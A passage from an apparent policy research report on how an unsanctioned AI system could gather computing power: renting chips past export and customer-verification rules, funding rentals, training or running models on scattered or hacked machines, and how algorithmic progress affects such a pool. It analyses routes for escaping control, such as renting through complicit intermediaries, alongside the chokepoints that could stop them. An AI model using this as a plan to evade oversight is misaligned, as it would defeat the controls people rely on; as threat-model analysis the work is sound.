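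This may make it harder for an unsanctioned AI system to rent abroad, since data centers will have to learn more about their customers. But the rule doesn't apply to customers from unrestricted countries, or to data centers that rent fewer than 760 H100s to customers from restricted ones. It probably doesn't cover rentals inside the United States either, because, as Tan notes, selling chips to an American company for domestic use is not an export.

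The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it explicit authority over remote access. That support makes it harder to argue that BIS already had the authority. Yet according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS now maintains that supplying chips abroad for such rentals has been illegal since 2023, a position that surprised many companies in Southeast Asia.

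The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The Senate had not voted on it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

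The European Union does not appear to have a general rule that cloud companies must verify their customers' identity. Its AI Act mainly regulates those who develop or use AI systems, and its NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies to manage security risks and report serious incidents. India, by contrast, has required cloud and data-center companies since 2022 to keep verified customer names and contact details for at least five years. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would help officials locate the chips but would not identify the people renting them.

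### What would a given budget rent?

The number of chips that a renter can keep running all year is:

chips = annual budget ÷ (hourly price × 8,760 hours)

At $2.50 an hour, one H100 costs $21,900 a year, so $10 million rents about 460 for a year. Prices vary with the chip, the length of the contract and the size of the order. Tencent's deal comes to $80,000 per B200, which is about $3 an hour per chip, or $1.22 per H100e, if it runs for three years. A customer who wants a few machines for a few weeks pays considerably more, so the table includes an assumed range of $2 to $4.

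For comparison, the last column shows how much computing power could be rented with a year's worldwide ransomware payments. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated those payments at about $814 million in 2024, down from $1.25 billion in 2023.

| Price per H100e-hour | Cost per year | $10 million rents | $814 million rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.22 (Tencent's deal, if it lasts three years) | $10,700 | 940 | 76,000 |
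| $2.00 | $17,500 | 570 | 46,000 |
| $2.50 | $21,900 | 460 | 37,000 |
| $4.00 | $35,000 | 290 | 23,000 |

Even $10 million would rent as much rated speed as all the PCs that mine Monero for criminals are estimated to have, though that estimate is highly uncertain, at 26 to 600 H100e. The rented chips would be far more useful, since each has 80 GB of memory and can serve many requests at once from a 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits per weight. But 460 H100s running at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would need about 13 months to repeat the training run of Llama 3 70B.

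The world's ransomware payments could cover continuous rental of about 37,000 H100s at $2.50 an hour each. That is 0.2% of the data-center stock at the end of 2025, or about 2% of what OpenAI used. Many separate groups share this income, and laundering it costs money. A system that somehow took in a tenth of it could afford 3,700 H100s, enough to repeat Llama 3 70B's training run in about seven weeks.

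A system with more money would be limited by the supply available to rent. Neoclouds may have 160,000 to 400,000 H100e open to new customers. Renting all of them at $2.50 an hour each would cost $3.5 billion to $8.8 billion a year, and that much demand would drive up prices.

### How easy is it to block payment?

Unlike hacking, renting exposes an unsanctioned system to its suppliers. The system has to keep paying rent, and a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. A large order normally involves a written contract and a credit check. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare AI chips to the materials for nuclear weapons and argue that governments can keep the chips from terrorists and small hostile states by recording where they are and monitoring shipments.

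But a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves say that checking customer information is a problem with no purely technical solution. Several companies may stand between the chipmaker and the user, including a server manufacturer, data-center owner, cloud company and reseller, and each may know only the next one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that under the November rule, suppliers may need to find out about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

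Inspections have not always stopped smuggling. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases includes a $120 million order so large that Nvidia sent staff to check that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. Officials are also short of staff. Tan reports that BIS already struggles to monitor shipments of physical chips, so cloud companies would have to do most of the checking of renters, and they lose revenue whenever they turn a customer away.

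Chipmakers have started to set their own conditions. Nvidia has said it will no longer supply companies that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Because the limit is a percentage, a company with 100,000 processors could still rent almost 50,000 to Chinese customers.

Blocking payment is therefore fairly easy once somebody has identified the account, but intermediaries can delay identification for a long time. The delay depends partly on what the customer does. Cloud companies generally say they don't monitor their customers' work, although Tan notes that they have the technical means to do so. They have little reason to investigate a quiet customer who pays on time, but attacks on other companies will soon bring complaints.

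The size of an order also affects how many questions a supplier asks. A few hundred H100s would be an ordinary order for a neocloud, but a customer renting tens of thousands would be one of its largest, and the neocloud would probably want to know who was paying and whether they could keep paying. An unsanctioned system could avoid some of this scrutiny by renting through an established company whose managers were willing to help or didn't know whom they were working for. It would then depend on people who could stop paying, report it or keep the chips for themselves.

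## Can scattered machines train or run a large model together?

Scattered machines can train or run a large model together, within limits. Groups without a shared data center have trained models of up to 72 billion weights over the internet. But each participant in the largest of these runs supplied at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and the run used only about a thousandth of the computing power used to train a leading model of 2025. Running a finished model across several homes is easier than training one, but it produces only a few tokens per second for each user.

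### Why training needs constant communication

At each training step, computers process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each of the model's weights. In data-parallel training, every machine holds a full copy of the model and works on a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients before the next step so that their copies stay identical.

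Data centers do this over links that carry hundreds of gigabits per second. Home connections typically upload at around 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which calculates how long ordinary data-parallel training would take at that speed. Its example is a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million:

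number of exchanges = (14.8 × 10¹²) ÷ (63 × 10⁶) ≈ 235,000

time per exchange = 2 × (671 × 10⁹ weights) × 32 bits ÷ (60 × 10⁶ bits per second) ≈ 8 days

The factor of 2 accounts for sending the corrections out and getting the averages back. Multiplying the two results gives about 5,000 years, not counting computation time. Each exchange could finish within ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million weights.

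A faster internet connection doesn't solve the problem. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a business connection of 10 gigabits per second could send the gradients of a model with only 560 million weights in under a second. Large companies can lay their own cables. Epoch AI sketches a network of 23 data centers along 4,800 km of dedicated fiber. Connecting them would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

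Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, suggest reserving "distributed" for one organization's training across several sites and "decentralized" for runs that pool many people's machines. Decentralized runs have to use the public internet, so they need ways to send far less data.

### Fewer and smaller exchanges

The best-known remedy is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues published in 2023. Each participant copies the shared weights and trains alone for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments. The participants then compare where they ended up with where they started, and average the differences:

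new shared weights = old shared weights − α × average of (old shared weights − each participant's weights)

Here α sets the size of the change. DiLoCo also adds part of the previous changes to each new one, which makes them less erratic. With 500 local steps per exchange, the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example would shrink to about ten. The original experiments covered models of up to 400 million weights, and *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) extended the method to 1.1 billion. It also found that sending the differences in 16 bits instead of 32 had no noticeable effect on the result.

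Later runs compressed the exchanges much further. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe how participants in that run divided their differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest from each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position:

compression = (4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added most of it to the next round, so small but persistent corrections were eventually sent. They also trained for 30 steps between exchanges, which brings the total reduction to about 4,400-fold. That would cut Epoch AI's 5,000 years to a little over one year.

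Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. They give this figure for connections limited to 110 megabits per second for uploads and 500 for downloads, but it is hard to reproduce from those settings. One compressed update for a 72-billion-weight model is about 2 GB, which takes well over two minutes to upload at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 megabits per second would take about ten minutes. The real connections were probably faster, and participants with ordinary home connections would have spent much more of their time waiting.

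### Splitting the model by layers

In DiLoCo and its successors, every participant has to hold the entire model. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the machine stores gradients and running averages of past gradients as well as the weights. At that rate, a model with 72 billion weights needs about 1,150 GB, which eight B200s can hold. Even a model with 8 billion weights needs 128 GB, four times the memory of an RTX 5090.

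Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. The first machine processes a piece of text and passes its intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. After the last layer, the corrections travel back along the same route. Wider models suit this method better, because doubling a model's width doubles the data machines exchange but quadruples the arithmetic.

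In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used this approach to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion weights, mostly on consumer graphics cards. They work for Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralized training. They divided the model's layers into seven groups, called stages, and several machines held copies of each stage. Every 4,096 tokens of text would normally produce 671 megabits of activations at each boundary between stages, which would take more than three seconds to send at 200 megabits per second.

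To reduce this, they restricted the form of the weights so that a machine could send each activation using about a hundredth as many numbers and the receiving machine could reconstruct it exactly. In the five middle stages, where outside contributors' machines worked, the median time per piece of text was then 139 milliseconds for communication and 276 for computation. To keep their copies similar, machines holding the same stage averaged a random 5% of their weights every 20 steps, and they continued training while the data was in transit.

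Machines can also split a long text between them. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) reports a test in which eight A100s trained a model with 800 million weights, each processing part of a 132,000-token text. Over links of 300 megabits per second, training was more than 20 times slower than over a fast network, but with compression it was almost as fast as on the fast network.

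### Letting scattered machines generate attempts

Reinforcement learning needs less communication between machines. A model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Machines can generate attempts without contacting one another, and only the machines that update the model's weights need fast links.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) split further training of QwQ-32B, a finished open-weight model with 32 billion weights, between a trusted cluster and outside contributors. The cluster made all the updates to the weights, while the contributors generated 4,096 attempts per round, 16 for each of 256 problems. The contributors' machines did about 4.5 times as much arithmetic as the cluster. They were allowed to use weights that were two rounds old, so nobody had to wait for a new version.

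The contributors still had to download 62 GB of new weights each round, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 megabits per second. At 100 megabits per second, the download would take 83 minutes, nearly four times as long as a training round, so the attempts would usually be out of date. The weights were also too large to fit on any single gaming card.

The gains were small. The score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. Kryś and colleagues cite a separate evaluation in which INTELLECT-2 appeared to do worse than the model it started from. They think reinforcement learning methods in general could be at fault, rather than the scattered machines. INTELLECT-2 is therefore good evidence that the division of labor works, though only weak evidence that it produces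 a better model.

### How much computing power does scattering waste?

Training a model across scattered machines wastes computing power in two ways. Chips sit idle while they wait for data, and the training is less effective because the machines' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges.

Idle time depends mainly on the connections between machines. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run for a 10-billion-weight model, chips were computing 96% of the time when all the participants were in the United States, but 83% when they were on several continents (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024). Pluralis-8B processed 63% as many tokens per unit of rated speed as a comparable training setup on H100s in one place.

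The loss from drifting copies grows with the number of participants. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one to eight nodes with DiLoCo has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. (A node here is one participant's machine or group of machines.) If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, the loss is:

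loss factor = 1.5^(log₈ *n*), where *n* is the number of nodes

Epoch AI's extrapolation implies that a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computing power as a single data center to train an equally good model, and a network of a million nodes would need about 15 times as much. Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and nobody has tested it anywhere near 10,000 nodes. The estimates are for DiLoCo, so newer methods may need less extra computing power.

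Comparing finished models is a rougher test, because their training data also differs. Lidin and colleagues tested several on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, against 41.7% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which was trained with about 40% more computing power. Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, slightly more than Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained on almost twice as many tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to select better training data.

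Avraham and colleagues trained a second copy of Pluralis-8B on the same data using a dedicated cluster, and its error was only slightly lower. But that copy used the same compression and ran for less than half as many steps. The result therefore shows that unreliable machines did little harm, but not how much harm the compression did.

### The largest runs so far

The earliest runs were tiny by current standards. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes volunteers who took 22 days to complete a training run that would have taken over three months on a server with eight V100s, an older data-center chip. By 2024, researchers had trained a 1.3-billion-weight model over 200-megabit-per-second links at roughly half the normal speed, according to *Decentralized Training Looms* (Long, 2024).

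The table lists the main runs since then. Where the developers give no FLOP total, the figure is 6 × weights × tokens.

| Run | Report published | Weights | Training tokens | FLOP | Machines working at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | December 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | up to 112 H100s in 14 nodes |
| INTELLECT-2 | May 2025 | 32 billion | reinforcement learning only | not published | a trusted cluster and outside contributors |
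| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 3 × 10²³ | not published |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | about 5 × 10²³ | up to 20 participants with at least eight B200s each |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² | about 100 machines |

Covenant-72B ran on about 400 H100e when all 20 places were filled. Pluralis-8B, the closest of these runs to a network of home computers, had only about 40 H100e. Someone with $10 million a year to spend could rent more computing power than either run used.

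In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had used about 1,000 times less computing power than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. It also found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020 and put the growth rate at about 20-fold per year, although a 600,000-fold increase over five full years is closer to 14-fold per year. Training runs for leading models were growing fivefold per year. If both rates continued, decentralized runs would catch up around the middle of 2031.

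The runs in the table suggest slower growth. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing power as INTELLECT-1, and its report appeared 15 months later, so growth was roughly fivefold per year. At that rate the gap would not close. However, this estimate rests on only two runs, and the developers of Pluralis-8B deliberately kept their run small to test consumer hardware.

The gap in speed may also be larger than Epoch AI thought. It credited Templar, the network that trained Covenant-72B, with 9 × 10¹⁷ effective FLOP/s, about 300 times less than a leading data center. But with 20 participants, each processing 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the network got through about 186,000 tokens per second:

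6 × (72 × 10⁹ weights) × 186,000 tokens per second ≈ 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

That is less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure, and nearly 4,000 times less than the data center.

### How large could a decentralized run become?

Researchers disagree about whether the internet limits this kind of training. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a leading model across ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Epoch AI was later more optimistic, arguing that stronger compression would have allowed INTELLECT-1's developers to train a model eight times larger, with 64 times the computing power. Sending data during training instead of between rounds might allow another fourfold increase.

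Together these improvements would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, about one-thirtieth of what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI expects other techniques to make up the difference, but notes that many of them are untested at this scale or in combination.

Epoch AI considers the supply of computing power a tighter limit than bandwidth, and uses earlier networks to estimate how much a decentralized project could attract. Folding@home's peak in 2020, at the headline figure of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, would provide the following in 100 days:

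(2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) × (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4. But the estimate is too high, because it uses the inflated headline figure and assumes that every chip runs at full speed. The network's native speed was probably 0.5 to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In Pluralis-8B, only about 24% of the machines' rated speed went into the model's arithmetic. At that efficiency, Folding@home's volunteers would have performed 1 to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, or two to six times as much as Covenant-72B used. The loss from drifting copies would reduce this further, and most of the cards had too little memory to take part.

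Bitcoin shows how much capital a network can attract when it pays its participants. Its mining machines and the buildings that house them are worth about $30 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin's machines are useless for AI, and investors with $30 billion to spend on AI chips would get more out of them by putting them in one place.

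The cards that mined Ethereum are a closer match. At their peak, their combined computing power was about half a million H100e. Running at 24% of that speed for 100 days, they would have provided about 10²⁷ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4 used. But most of them had far less than the 24 GB of memory that contributors to Pluralis-8B needed, and spreading the work across millions of nodes could waste more than nine-tenths of the total.

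Epoch AI concludes that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current rate of growth could therefore continue for three to six years. But at the 20-fold annual growth it reports, a 50-fold increase would take only about 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Epoch AI also doubts that decentralized developers will gather enough computing power to match the leading companies this decade.

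### Running one model across several homes

A machine that can hold a whole copy of a trained model can run it independently. Running a model on scattered machines becomes difficult when it is too large for any one of them.

Suppose four homes each have an RTX 5070 with 12 GB of memory. Together they can hold Llama 3 70B at 4 bits per weight, which takes 35 GB. Each token has to pass through all four machines, so with a delay of 50 milliseconds between homes, the time per token is:

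35 GB ÷ 672 GB per second + (4 × 50 milliseconds) ≈ 0.25 seconds

That is about four tokens per second, and the machines spend most of that time waiting for messages. Bandwidth hardly matters here, because the activations for a single token take only about 16 kilobytes, but it does matter for long prompts. At 60 megabits per second, the activations for a 4,000-token prompt would take almost nine seconds to pass from each home to the next.

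Petals is an open-source system that splits large models across volunteers' graphics cards. In 2022 its developers reported about one token per second for BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, and they later reported up to six tokens per second for Llama 2 70B.

Splitting a model across machines therefore gives a single user little advantage over one suitable computer. A desktop PC with 64 GB of main memory could run Llama 3 70B at up to 2.6 tokens per second, and a Mac with 64 GB of fast memory at up to 16. A task requiring 10,000 tokens of reasoning would take the four homes more than 40 minutes.

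Total output can be much higher if the four machines handle many requests at once. Each card needs 13 milliseconds to read its share of the weights, so it could work on about 19 requests in the time one token takes to pass through all four machines. Together the cards would generate up to about 75 tokens per second, if they had enough memory for all those requests. Each request would still progress at four tokens per second, so an unsanctioned AI system could use this setup for many separate tasks but not to think quickly about one problem.

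Developers can also reduce the number of trips between machines. A small model on one machine can guess several tokens ahead, and the large model can check them all in a single pass. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a model that produces an entire sequence each time data passes through the network. The researchers ran models of up to 75.8 billion weights this way on three machines connected by the internet. But the method requires a model designed for it, so it would not speed up existing open-weight models. Their evidence on quality also comes from small training experiments.

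### What if the owners have not agreed?

All of these training runs relied on willing participants. INTELLECT-1 accepted only approved contributors, who supplied servers with H100s. New contributors joined every few days, and the whole run paused for 30 to 60 minutes whenever one had to download the model. Covenant-72B was open to anyone with the hardware and rewarded participants through a blockchain. On average, 24 participants submitted updates each round and about 17 had theirs accepted, so a replacement was usually ready when somebody left.

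The runs also depended on central services. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through a commercial storage company, and a validator chose which updates to use. Pluralis admitted each machine to its run, assigned it a stage, and ran the first and last stages on its own machines, which supplied 30% of the network's rated speed. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training network had operated without any central control by mid-2025, although several developers were aiming to do so. Someone trying to stop such a run could therefore start with a few servers instead of hundreds of homes.

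Pluralis-8B is the best test of consumer hardware, but few home computers could have joined. Contributors needed at least 24 GB of graphics memory, 80 GB of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median contributed machine had 504 GB of main memory, while only about 5% of the gaming computers in Valve's survey have even 64 GB. Many of the contributed machines were probably workstations or rented servers with consumer cards.

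A machine in one of the middle stages also had to send about 35 megabits per second continuously, judging from the run's total speed and the size of the compressed activations. That is more than half of a typical home connection's upload capacity and adds up to about 11 terabytes per month. The owner of a hacked computer, or the internet provider, might well notice.

Captured machines would probably also come and go too often. About 60 contributors took part in Pluralis-8B at any one time, and 607 departures in five weeks imply an average stay of about three and a half days. Training continued well despite this turnover, and it recovered within a few thousand steps after many machines were suddenly lost. But each new machine first spent 500 steps bringing its copy up to date, which took almost seven hours at the run's usual speed. A home computer that is on for six hours a day would be switched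 off before it finished.

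## How fast is the computing power needed for a given capability falling?

The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability probably falls several-fold each year, and perhaps tenfold or more, because developers keep finding better methods and data. A pool of captured or rented machines can therefore become more useful without growing. In 2025, models small enough to run on one gaming card matched scores that leading models had reached 6 to 12 months earlier. But the owners of large data centers benefit from the same improvements and keep adding chips, so a fixed pool can fall further behind them even as it gains new abilities.

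### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, then:

FLOP needed after *t* years = FLOP needed now ÷ *r*ᵗ

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which *r* is 3, so a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. Cheaper chips, by contrast, don't increase what a pool can do if its machines stay the same.

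Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate *r*. The simpler one is to choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and measure how quickly that minimum fell. Few models qualify at each level, so a single pair can produce an absurd result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the improvement would be 240-million-fold per year.

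The other way is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 AI models on a common scale, using their scores on 38 benchmarks (standard tests). They assumed that a score depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. The original GPT-4 comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then related capability to training compute:

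capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of using more compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Models in the same family, such as the four sizes of Llama 2, share a recipe and differ mainly in compute, so they show what *k* is. Ho and colleagues averaged three Llama families and got 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 per year:

annual reduction in compute = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

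However, the estimate depends on which of the three families is used. Used alone, the first two give reductions of 5-fold and 4-fold per year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues do not know why the Llama 3.1 figure is so much higher. Their full range runs from 1-fold, which would mean no progress, to 50-fold.

### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold per year

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, used the simpler approach for models released between 2023 and 2025. Its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computing power needed for a given capability fell 16-fold a year, based on the median across capability levels, or nearly 60-fold, based on a weighted average.

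The last column of the table applies each rate to a capability that first took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

| Estimate | What it covers | Reduction per year | Range | FLOP needed two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and co-authors, 2024 | first stage of training, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | leading models, without distilled ones | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | 6 × 10²³ |
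| Epoch AI's review, 2026 | all training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | 2 × 10²³ |
| MIRI, 2025 | catching up with existing capabilities | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 | 6 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²² |

The range for MIRI belongs to its overall judgment, a 20-fold reduction per year, which also takes earlier studies into account.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of general text. Later estimates include at least some of the gains from post-training, which teaches the pre-trained model to follow instructions or work through problems. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, brought a roughly tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

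MIRI also studied how quickly others can repeat something a leading developer has already done. This is usually easier than doing it first, because followers know it is possible and can often learn from the leader's model, for example through distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output. Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled, but MIRI included them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to make new ones. MIRI's approach is more relevant to an unsanctioned AI system trying to reproduce an old capability.

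MIRI's numbers are fragile, though. The rates at individual capability levels range from 2-fold to about 30,000-fold per year. The highest is for a level that xAI's Grok 3 reached first, using a very large training run. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, but AI methods had not improved that much in a week. Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Ho's co-authors, objected that such wasteful models were driving the results. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowered the higher estimate to 44-fold but left the median at 16-fold, and Shah withdrew that objection.

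He still thinks the estimate is too high, mainly because newer models are more often tuned to the tests. But he agrees that 3-fold is too low for catching up. For one capability level, he predicted a 13-fold reduction in the computing power needed over the year to September 2026, and MIRI predicted 20-fold, which is close given how much the published estimates vary.

Others doubt the fast rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, whose author claims no expertise in the subject, cites nanochat, a small open-source project that matches GPT-2 from 2019 at one six-hundredth of the cost. That means the cost fell about 2.5-fold per year over roughly seven years, and some of the fall comes from cheaper hardware.

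### Do small users get the same gains?

Some improvements help small training runs less than large ones. Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarizes the research, innovations that work better at larger scale account for most of the gains in pre-training efficiency over the past decade. All other innovations together contributed less than a tenfold gain.

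If so, part of the measured progress is available only to larger training runs, and a fixed pool of computing power would improve more slowly than the headline rates imply. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying their results to modern models means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude. Better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent progress, might help small runs as much as large ones.

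Covenant-72B, one of the decentralized training runs described earlier, slightly outscored Llama 2 70B on one exam with a little over half the training compute. It came more than two and a half years later, so training efficiency improved only about 1.2-fold per year. Spreading the work across many sites lost some of the efficiency gain, and the developers probably lacked the leading companies' data. One exam is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that training efficiency on a scattered pool of computers would improve 6-fold or 20-fold per year.

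### What can run on one gaming card?

An unsanctioned system is more likely to run an existing open-weight model than to train one, so the size of a capable model may matter more than the computing power needed to train it. Epoch AI found that open-weight models that fit on a single RTX 5090 trailed the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months on four measures. For each measure, the table shows the best score by a small model and the first leading model to match or beat it, based on Epoch AI's data to August 2025.

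| Measure | Best small model, July 2025 | First leading model to do as well | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 74% | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam) | EXAONE 4.0 32B, 82% | o1, December 2024 | 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 53 | o3-mini, January 2025 | 6 months |
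| LMArena (users choose between two answers) | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 1,382 | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |

These models have 31 or 32 billion weights, which take more than 60 GB at 16 bits. The card has 32 GB of memory, so it can hold only a quantized copy, which may score slightly lower.

Few gaming cards have that much memory. Models of about 14 billion weights fit on a more common 12 GB card, and the best of these in Epoch AI's data was Qwen3 14B. It scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index in April 2025, less than five months after a leading model first passed that score. But no model that small had done better by August, when GPT-5 scored 69, so by then the best models for ordinary gaming cards were at least eight months behind the leading models.

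Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. *How far behind are open models* found that open-weight models of any size were 4 to 6 months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If small models gain as much from tuning, their lag in practical use would be about 10 to 16 months.

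Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) put the lag for consumer cards at "a year or less". Newer figures cover open-weight models of all sizes, most of which may need far more than one card. The best of them trailed closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's overall capability index, in data from January 2026 onward. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in hacking and related skills in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning. Models that run on a single card can't be ahead of the best open-weight model, so the lag for home machines is at least this long. The lag in hacking is probably the most relevant to a system that needs to capture computers.

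A larger survey, *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), measured model size directly, using the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests. Among models that averaged at least 35%, the 25th-percentile size fell about tenfold in a year. A tenfold reduction would cut the memory a model needs from 140 GB to 14 GB, so it could run on a gaming card instead of a server. But this measure can fall just because people upload more small models, even if the smallest capable model stays the same size. The highest average was only 52%, so the survey provides little evidence about the most capable systems.

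Puri also estimated the computing power needed to generate the material for disinformation and fraud on the scale of past cases. Ten V100s, together rated at little more than one H100e, would meet even the highest estimates. The calculation assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion weights are good enough for the work, which Puri acknowledges is not fully proven.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

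Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford a given capability. For example, training a model to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone can get a better model for the same money, including those who spend the most.

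Pilz and colleagues consider three groups: large investors who advance the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small projects. The large investors reach a new capability first. As costs fall, the companies and eventually the individuals reach it. By then the large investors have moved on to capabilities that nobody else can afford.

For simplicity, Pilz and colleagues assume that each group's spending stays constant, that all groups learn of improvements equally quickly, and that each group can use only models it has trained itself. The first two assumptions understate the leaders' advantage, because large companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. The third overstates it, because anyone who can download a model's weights gets its capabilities at once, without any training compute.

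Ho and colleagues' scale can illustrate both effects on one pool of machines. Suppose the pool can train a model as good as the original GPT-4, which scores 1.60, when the best model in the world is GPT-5, which scores 2.65. By their formula, reaching GPT-5's level with the same methods would take about 500 times as much compute as the pool's training run. The pool never grows, so its models improve only through algorithmic progress, by about 0.3 units per year. The world's best models improve by 0.55 units per year because leading developers also use more compute each year. Suppose also that some dangerous task requires a score of 2.50, about the level of OpenAI's o3.

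| Year | Pool | Frontier | Gap | Has the pool reached 2.50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
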